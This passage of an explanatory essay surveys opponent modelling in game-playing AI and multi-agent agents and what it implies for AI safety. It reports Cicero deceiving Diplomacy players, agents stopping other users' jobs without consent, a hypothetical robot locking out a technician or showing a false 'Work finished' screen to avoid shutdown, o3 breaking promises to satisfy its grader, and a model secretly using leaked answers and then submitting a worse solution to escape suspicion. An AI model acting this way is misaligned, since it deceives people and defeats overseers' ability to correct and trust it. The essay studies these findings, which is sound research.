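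KataGo's training site lists a new strongest network from April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that a later transformer version makes fewer errors in complicated fights. But the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that a transformer alone would stop ring attacks.

People can also beat KataGo without such an attack if they get a head start. In July 2026, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞, describes the deciding game as a steady contest over territory.

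### Language models at poker

Language models have read a great deal about how people play poker but have trouble using it. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) had three general-purpose models from spring 2026 play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard, a strong program that plays close to equilibrium. In one hand from an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

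PokerSkill gives the language model rules that expert players wrote. Ordinary code identifies the type of hand, the cards on the table and the pattern of betting, then selects the relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions. The model chooses one of those actions. The table shows big blinds won per 100 hands, with one standard error.

| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
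| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules with no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The rules alone did as well as the best unaided model, and GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than either. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance, given the margins of error. With the rules, all three models lost less than Slumbot, a former computer champion, which lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program in a separate test.

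PokerSkill still plays against an assumed opponent. Its rules include inferences from betting, such as that a player who has called twice and then checks probably lacks a very strong hand, because they would have raised earlier with one. But the same inferences apply to every opponent, and the language model keeps its conversation only until the end of the hand, so it can't learn one player's habits. This test also couldn't show much skill at exploitation, because an opponent close to equilibrium makes few mistakes.

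### Opponent shaping

Most exploitation methods treat the opponent's habits as fixed. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker program to exploit weak play, calls it a standard assumption that flawed opponents do not adapt. In opponent shaping, the program instead predicts how the opponent will learn from the program's actions, and chooses those actions partly for their effect on that learning.

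Suppose the caller in the betting game calls half of all bets for the first 20 hands. For the next 80 hands, it calls every bet if calling has been profitable and folds every time if it hasn't. During the first 20 hands, the bettor averages 0.75 chips per hand however often it bluffs, so a bettor that models only the caller's present policy has no reason to prefer one bluffing rate over another. A bettor that also models the caller's learning has a reason to bluff at every opportunity, because this makes calling profitable. If the caller learns to call every bet, the bettor then stops bluffing and averages 1.00. Its expected total is 20 × 0.75 + 80 × 1.00 = 95 chips, compared with 75 from equilibrium play throughout.

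To plan how to change the caller's habits, the betting program needs an estimate of the caller's learning rule, but it doesn't need to model what the caller believes or wants.

Shaping can also benefit both players when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores more in the current round, so a program that treats the other player's behaviour as fixed will defect. A shaping program can instead cooperate first and then copy the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, a partner who always cooperates gets 30 points, and one who always defects gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A partner who learns from these results has a reason to cooperate, which earns the shaping program 3 points a round instead of 1.

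## Negotiation, many players and environments without fixed rules

In chess and two-player poker, a program can protect itself without any information about its opponent, because the opponent can gain only what the program loses. When players can also gain together, a program that prepares for the worst case may miss every deal, so it needs to estimate what its actual partners will do.

### A bargain with no safe value

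Suppose two players each write down a claim on 10 points without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise both get nothing.

Whatever a player claims, the other can claim 10 and leave them with nothing. Every claim therefore has a minimax value of 0, which gives no reason to prefer one over another. The game also has many equilibria. When the two claims add up to exactly 10, such as 8 and 2 or 5 and 5, neither player gains by changing only their own claim.

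Self-play may settle on a poor choice among these equilibria. Copies of a program could learn to claim 8 in the first seat and 2 in the second, which wastes no points. If the program then takes the first seat against a person who expects an even split and claims 5, the claims total 13 and both get nothing.

A program that predicts its partner can avoid this. If it estimates that 80% of people claim 5 and 20% claim 3, it earns 5 by claiming 5 but only 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 on average by claiming 7. If the players can talk first, the program may also be able to change its partner's claim. Suppose announcing a claim of 6 would lead 90% of people to claim 4 and the rest to claim 5. The program would then average 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so it should make the announcement and claim 6.

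### How Cicero played Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which prediction and persuasion both matter. Seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for cities and regions called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Players can promise to use their units to support each other's attacks, but the rules don't require them to keep their word.

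In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why they could not rely on self-play alone. An earlier self-play program of theirs was superhuman at two-player versions of the game. It did poorly in games with several people, even without talking, because it had not learned what people expect of an ally.

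Cicero therefore begins with a network that imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages. The network uses the board and the conversation so far to estimate how likely a player is to submit each possible set of orders. The researchers call this estimate the anchor policy.

Imitation alone can mislead, because the network may learn accidental links between words and moves. Cicero corrects for this by assuming that players also want to do well. It predicts that player i will choose the policy π that maximises

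u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the policy's expected value for player i, given what the others are likely to do, and τ is the anchor policy. D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the cost of departing. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected value. Since each player's best policy depends on the others', the algorithm updates them all repeatedly and averages the results.

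Suppose England has just promised to withdraw a fleet. Given that message, the anchor policy assigns 80% probability to England withdrawing and 20% to it attacking. Attacking would be worth 0.5 to England and withdrawing 0.3. With λ = 1, the predicted probability of withdrawal is 77%, close to the anchor. With λ = 0.1, it falls to 35%, because the smaller λ gives more weight to what England would gain by breaking its promise. Cicero has no separate test for lies during play, but this calculation lowers the predicted probability that a player will keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them.

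Cicero bases its prediction for each player only on the messages it has exchanged with that player, so it does not assume that the target of a secret attack knows about the plan. It then samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders, giving more weight to those that fit coordinated play, and chooses its own orders to do best against them. A small additional term keeps its choice close to what a person might do.

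### From plans to messages

The planned orders also control what Cicero writes. Cicero takes the orders it currently plans to submit and, from the orders the recipient might plausibly choose, picks the set that would help Cicero most. A language model writes messages to fit both sets. Bakhtin and colleagues trained this model on human messages labelled with the orders they implied. The labels came from a network trained on games in which the players appeared to be truthful.

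Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. Some look for nonsense or contradictions with the planned orders. Another estimates how the message would change every player's moves and rejects it if those changes would make Cicero's plan less valuable, for example because the message would warn the victim of an attack. Cicero revises its plan after every message it sends or receives.

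Experts judged that 93% of the language model's unfiltered messages agreed with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that received neither the planned orders nor the state of the board. In 40 games against 82 people in an online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Meta did not tell the other players that Cicero was a program.

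On the scale of opponent modelling, Cicero mainly estimates policies. It also plans how to influence other players to a limited extent, because its last filter predicts how people will react to a message. But it considers only how a conversation will affect the current turn's moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that it does not model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game.

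### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, a definition that a program can meet without having beliefs of its own. They give several examples from Cicero's games:

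- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England against any invasion there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- It agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

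Another account comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems. He says Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. When it planned to attack a player, the filter rejected honest messages because they would have revealed the plan, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. If its plans still involved working with a player after an unwelcome move, it often apologised the next turn for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people in the training data. The excuse often worked, though less well when Cicero repeated it to the same player.

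The planned orders for the current turn controlled only part of what Cicero wrote. A network that imitates people supplied the orders for later turns, and no planned order determined whether Cicero should claim to have missed a message or to have a girlfriend. The language model could produce these false statements because people write such things. The North Sea promise is harder to explain as a change of plan because, as Park and colleagues point out, Cicero had already arranged the attack with Germany. Cicero deceived people by their definition, but the examples do not show that it searched for effective lies.

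In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that some players were programs. Their software compared the moves that players promised with the moves they made. Cicero won 20 of the games.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% |
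| Person to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 1.5% |

These rates are rough because only about half the cases that the software flagged were real broken commitments, and it could not detect a false promise of a general alliance. People nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor judges of lying and correctly identified only five lies by other people. They admitted to lying in 273 messages to Cicero (about 5% of those they sent it) and 45 messages to each other (about 2%).

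The evidence that talking helped Cicero is weak. In the same games, people followed 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions to change their moves, compared with 21.1% of such suggestions from other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven players could communicate. The best form of communication gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Talking might matter more in games with people, but Cicero's tactics probably account for most of its success.

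A program can also mislead people without words. Diplodocus, another Meta program, played a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus invaded an Austrian home centre, then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical reason. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and left some positions open, and Diplodocus immediately attacked. As with the feint in chess, this doesn't show that the program represented Zijlstra's trust.

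### Language models as negotiators

General-purpose language models can now play such games without Cicero's special design. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a paper from August 2025, presents software that lets any language model play the full game, and contrasts this with Cicero's extensive training on human games. It also cites a 2024 comparison across several games in which no language model matched human players and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play.

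Games with hidden roles, in which some players secretly work against the rest, test deception more directly. Park and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 "killed" other players in such a game while persuading the survivors that it was innocent. This shows that a general-purpose model could deceive successfully when the rules rewarded deception, but not how often it did so or how much it gained.

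*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) is a much broader comparison, covering 39 language models over 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, word association and a bargaining game. In the bargaining game, the players can exchange messages, but neither knows how much the other values each item, and neither gets anything unless they agree.

| Model | Overall rating |
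|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-rated | 78 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon gives it an expected score of about 59% in a match between them. Gemini 4 Carbon also ranked at or near the top on all six abilities the researchers distinguished, including reasoning about other players' beliefs.

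Other models had more uneven strengths. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost identical overall ratings, but Opus 5 won their matches in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker (118 to 82) and bargaining. This is some evidence that searching a visible board and dealing with hidden cards or preferences are partly separate skills.

The ratings compare models with each other, not with people. They also reduce every match to a win, a draw or a loss, so they do not measure how much two bargainers gained together. In the two team games, each model's partner is a copy of itself, so the ratings give little information about whether a model can cooperate with strangers. Failure to cooperate with strangers was the main weakness of self-play in Diplomacy.

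### What an open environment removes

Diplomacy still has a fixed map, seven players and a list of legal orders, whereas an open environment has no fixed list of players, actions or rules, and the effects of an action last beyond the task. When an AI agent negotiates an office lease for a company, for example, another bidder may appear halfway through. The agent could offer a higher rent, offer to repaint the building, or write to the landlord's bank. The city may change its planning rules, and the agent's behavior may affect the company's next negotiation.

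Each of these takes away something that game programs depend on:

- **The list of players.** A program cannot prepare for every combination of replies if it cannot tell who might reply.
- **The list of actions.** Minimax has to compare all the possible replies. With no limit on them, there is nearly always some reply that ruins the plan, so the worst case gives little guidance.
- **The known rules.** AlphaZero can work out exactly which position follows a move. The leasing agent has to guess how the landlord will react, and it can't return to the same moment to try another offer.
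- **The end of the game.** A chess program eventually reaches a win, a draw or a loss. A lease that saves money this year may cost the company its reputation later.

Provers also lack a complete list of actions, but Lean can check each tactic exactly. The leasing agent has no equivalent check for whether an offer was good.

### Harm that no agent plans

Several agents can also cause harm together when none of them intends to. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for something they shared. It compared a single coordinating agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent.

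In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small to run all their jobs. The table shows how much of the best achievable value each arrangement produced.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could communicate | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not communicate | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams were more passive. When the number of Sonnet 5 agents rose from 4 to 16, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often interfered with each other, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a good result for the group could still involve harm to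 individual users.

In another environment, the agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, some agent changed the shared order in a way that violated the request. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues used Opus 5 to identify these claims, including those in its own runs, and did not check its judgements against human ones. They also found no proof that these claims or the changes to the order caused the poor results.

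One cause was timing. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message arrived after the agent had ordered. When the researchers reran failed attempts without changing anything, Opus 5 met the request in 46% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 30%. When they blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages, the figures were 73% and 62%.

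Agents can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave a single agent or a team of nine the task of building software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least

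(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. All of them ran on Anthropic models, and every agent in a team used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. With the two weakest models, the gap was between 1 and 5 points. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's capability therefore did not reliably predict how safely a team of its copies would act.

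Each agent in the sepsis teams tended to stay within its own part of the work. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap, but for much less of it in the news task.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Letting agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

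Sometimes agents fail because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same information had to divide themselves between options to complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average for OpenAI's Sol from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Across all groups, about as many agents chose the main option with different numbers as with a shared one. Different numbers helped because they spread the choices more evenly within each group.

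In these studies, better predictions of the other agents' actions, or simply more attention to their messages, would often have reduced the harm. The harm did not come from one agent outplanning the others.

### Does looking further ahead pay in a noisy world?

An open environment also limits how far ahead planning is useful. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that this makes a takeover by a long-term planner less likely. They accepted that AI would surpass people at many skills, but doubted that planning years ahead would give it the decisive advantage it would need to defeat people who had powerful AI tools of their own.

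Their main reason is that forecasts lose accuracy as they reach further ahead, particularly when many people's decisions affect the outcome. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore expected AI to be more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive.

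They supported this with Swedish army test scores. Heads of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors 1.2. This is weak evidence about AI because the scores cover only the human range and companies choose leaders for many other reasons.

They also argued that long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining a plan, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a program that learns only from final success would almost never receive a useful signal.

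Four years later, part of the argument has held up well. Many of AI's greatest successes are those of an AI engineer, on tasks whose results can be checked. Barak and Edelman called such tasks short-term, however long the work takes. The formal proofs described earlier are examples, including the one that took 95 hours. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that the coding agent Claude Code would write over 20% of public contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026.

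The argument about learning has held up less well. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaZero, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. By 2026, developers were routinely using it to teach language models mathematics and programming, as Dharna and colleagues describe. A program can also learn much more from a checker that reports errors along the way than from final success alone.

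In *Worse Together*, the unpredictability of other actors was not the main obstacle to planning. In a third environment, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. With the clinic just as crowded, more explicit instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single coordinator without those instructions achieved 84.3%.

Cicero's results suggest a different weakness in the argument. It reasoned about conversations only one turn at a time and relied on a value function for the longer term, yet it scored twice as much as its human opponents. An AI system could therefore gain a large advantage among many competing actors without forecasting far ahead. However, Diplomacy has fixed rules, and those games lasted about two hours. Barak and Edelman's proposed test would compare a company run by AI with one run by people who have AI advisers, and would take years.

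## The argument that modelling other agents makes planning dangerous

Cicero had to predict people in order to do well, but a theorem prover has nobody to predict. Some AI safety researchers think this difference matters for safety, and have proposed building powerful AI systems that contain no detailed model of people. Their reasons combine into an argument with four steps:

1. The strategies that people fear from AI, such as deceiving, manipulating and outmanoeuvring them, work through other agents' beliefs and responses.
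2. A planner can find these strategies only if its model contains those beliefs and responses.
3. Planners in formal domains, such as theorem provers, contain none.
4. So keeping models of people out of an AI system keeps the danger out.

### The case for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to try building AI without human models, meaning any part of a system that has learned to predict or imitate people's values, approval or thinking. One reason is that human models could make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs the transport network for a new city, and people review the design before it is built. If the AI has learned only about transport, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably is good. If it has also learned what reviewers like, the design may only look good.

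Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the AI's designs are good, and that the reviewers approve every good design but miss the flaws in one in ten bad ones. If the AI's mistakes don't depend on the reviewers, the share of approved designs that are good is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 98%. If the AI makes only the mistakes that the reviewers miss, they approve everything, and the share is only 80%, the same as before review, so the review has added no information. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

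They accept that leaving out human models would not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep rejecting odd designs and adjusting the AI until one passes may end up selecting a design that fools them. But they expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure in a system that itself searches for designs people will approve.

Human models also make programming errors more dangerous. A sign error that reversed the objective of a puzzle-solving system would make it fail to solve puzzles, but the same error in a system built to satisfy people's preferences could make it work against them. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A good psychological model also makes it easier to hide activity from people and find gaps in their security.

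In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of this idea called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was reasoning about nothing else. Hubinger expected such a model to be much less able to trick people. He also thought that learning to model agents such as people might make a system more likely to become an agent itself.

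Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands materials and machines but can model minds only in ways its programmers have approved. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided talking about people's inner states. Yudkowsky hoped this restriction would make the AI less able to deceive its programmers or improve its own design, and less likely to simulate people in so much detail that the simulations could suffer.

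Yudkowsky ranked tasks similarly in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo. He hoped that humanity, if it survived at all, might do so by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems (molecular-scale machines). He called even this lethally dangerous, but less so than having the superintelligence solve alignment, which he thought would require it to write AI code and model human psychology "in tremendous detail". This only partly supports the argument, because writing AI code could be dangerous without any knowledge of psychology.

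In a 2021 report on whether AI systems will seek power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses a broader condition called strategic awareness. A system meets it if it plans with a fairly accurate model of what gaining power over people and the world would bring. A chess program lacks strategic awareness, and so does Cicero, which predicts what people will do only within the board game Diplomacy. Since power over the world includes control of computers, money and electricity, an AI could have much of this awareness while knowing little about what anyone believes.

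### Power in an empty building

Some of the strategies people fear do not depend on anyone's beliefs. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. If nobody could stop such a machine, it would not need to deceive anyone.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that a milder tendency, to keep options open, can arise with only one agent present. Suppose a robot is alone in a building. It can switch itself off for good, or go down a corridor to either a kitchen or a workshop, where it will stay. Its objective scores each of the three end states and ignores what happens on the way. If the scores are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. Switching off gets the highest score in two of the six, so the corridor is the better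 choice in the other four.

A symmetry explains why more assignments favour the corridor than favour switching off. If switching off is best under an assignment, exchanging the scores of "off" and "kitchen" makes the corridor best. Every assignment that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours the corridor, and the two assignments that give the workshop the top score also favour the corridor.

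The general theorem concerns Markov decision processes, in which one agent moves among a fixed, finite set of states and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The agent follows an optimal policy, here one that earns the highest possible average score over unlimited time. Suppose one action's set of possible long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another action's set, and these outcomes share no states with any other outcomes that could be best. An objective's scores can be rearranged among the states in different ways. Of the rearrangements that favour one of the two actions over the other, at least half favour the action with the larger set.

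Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average score an agent could achieve from that state across a range of objectives. If each end state's score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such scores.

Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, whereas staying on leaves many outcomes open, so most objectives favour staying on. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Most ways of scoring the game favour staying alive, though most are nothing like the real one. The ghosts affect the calculation only through the rule that gives the next state, so the player could avoid them without representing their beliefs or goals.

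The argument's opening premise leaves out an important group of the strategies people fear, including resisting shutdown and holding on to resources. However, the theorem covers only optimal policies in settings where the agent can see the whole state. It also gives every rearrangement of the scores equal weight, although designers try to choose good objectives. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when this would happen.

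Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on this subject often conflate. The first is that power would help many kinds of agents achieve their goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents would pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the theorem does not establish it.

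Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. His version uses decision trees and lets the agent have any preferences over the final outcomes. It supports the idea that power is useful for most goals, but also shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about what the agent wants, so the idea often gives no prediction. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which in an inhabited world would include power over people.

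### Getting round people without modelling their minds

Libratus computed when to bluff from the cards and the bets alone, so even a strategy that depends on what an opponent can't see does not require a model of that opponent's mind. This counts against the argument even in the case of deception, which seems to support it better because deceiving people means changing what they believe.

A planner can also stop people from intervening while modelling them only as moving obstacles. Suppose the robot now has a ten-hour task, and in each hour there is a 10% chance that a technician comes in and switches it off. The robot's model represents the technician only as something that sometimes comes through the door. The chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the robot can lock the door, the chance rises to 100%, so a search for the best plan will find one that includes locking it. The technician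 then loses control of the robot, even though its model contains nothing about what the technician wants or expects.

If the door has no lock but there is a screen beside it, the model gives the robot no reason to display anything. Suppose the robot also has a record of past visits, in which the technician visits in only 1% of the hours when the screen reads "Work finished". Displaying that message raises the chance of finishing to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The robot has then given the technician a false belief by choosing a message that makes visits less likely, but its model still represents the technician only by an estimated policy, the third of the five grades of opponent modelling.

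The second premise is therefore too strong. To find a deceptive plan by search, a planner needs to predict how people will respond, but it does not have to represent their beliefs. A behaviourist can train a pigeon without a theory of what the pigeon thinks, and a crude record of what people do after each message could similarly support crude manipulation. This is a problem for the proposal on Arbital to limit how detailed the AI's models of minds can be.

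As with the feint in chess, a model of beliefs would still help in situations the record doesn't cover. If the technician had once found unfinished work behind a screen reading "Work finished", a planner with such a model could predict that the message would no longer work and invent a better one.

### The grader as a second agent

Lean applies fixed rules, so a prover gains nothing by representing it as an agent. The premise that planners in formal domains contain no model of people would hold for a network trained only on formal statements, but it doesn't hold for the strongest provers of 2026, which are language models trained on a vast amount of human writing.

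Training can also introduce another party, the grader, into a technical task. After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so watching the model work is not enough to tell which it has learned.

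Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model was following its grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents might describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, while the other copy's documents would reverse these preferences. If both copies used the style they had been trained to believe the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader and not the users.

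The documents had to describe two parties in conflict because, when documents in early trials gave only one party's preference, the models guessed that the others shared it. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided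 more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, the leadership or EU law. The model's choices between two of the other parties changed comparatively little over the run.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. Half of the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other half reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

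| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep its promise, and usually did when it believed that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. The increase over training was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but uncertain on two other sets of coding tasks.

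These versions of o3 treated the grader as a party whose preferences could conflict with those of others, and they chose their actions accordingly, even though the grader is automated and software tests have no beliefs. In that sense, a technical task with a grader has a second agent.

Some models also consider what a person checking their work might think. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. In it, a model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is planned influence on the scale of opponent modelling, since the model predicted suspicion and acted to prevent it.

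These results come from general-purpose language models and coding tasks, so they do not show that a network trained only against Lean would learn to represent a judge. But a formal checker can't do everything developers want from a judge. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent used a language model to rank unfinished proofs by how plausible they seemed, and a draft could rise in such a ranking by looking convincing.

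### Does skill at mathematics bring skill with people?

Even a system that started with no information about people might become better at dealing with them as it became better at mathematics. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021. Ngo expected that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to stone handaxes and to other people. He argued that understanding this reasoning makes it more plausible that an AI's skill at theorems would extend to making handaxes and manipulating people. He compared this to an AI that learns to drive red cars well and can then drive blue ones too, whether or not its developers want that.

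Ngo answered that evolution and AI training reward different things. Human ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and live in groups that rewarded the pursuit of power, while a network trained on mathematics does not. Evolution also did very little to optimise brains for science. Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky granted some truth in this, but said that people who did not understand what the two abilities had in common would overestimate how far they could push one without getting the other.

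They were closer on formal proof. Yudkowsky thought that a "shallow" prover might settle a theorem only mildly beyond human reach by memorising many patterns from self-play and searching deeply. He also thought that building a superhuman prover that was not an agent would plausibly be much easier than building other kinds of powerful AI safely. He objected that no formal proof would stop other people from building a dangerous AI. He said that more useful scientific work requires hypotheses about the real world and a search for experiments that can distinguish between them, and that people also have to understand and judge the results.

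The proofs of 2026 do not settle the disagreement, because the language models that found them had also learned from human writing. Any skill these models have with people could have come from that writing rather than from mathematics.

Researchers have found transfer in the opposite direction, from games to mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, with no mathematics problems. One model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Models that had already had more training gained much less, and one that had learned to reason at length improved by 1.4 points.

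Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for common patterns in the written reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of its games but only 28% of its solutions. This suggests that the model learned orderly reasoning habits that are useful in both. A third pattern, "pattern recognition", is weak evidence of a shared skill, because in poker it could mean noticing that an opponent bluffs a lot, and in mathematics it could mean noticing that the sum of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 3.

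One comparison in the study comes closer to Yudkowsky's claim. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on each game, then tested them on games they had not been trained on. One of these was Truth and Deception, which the copies played against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

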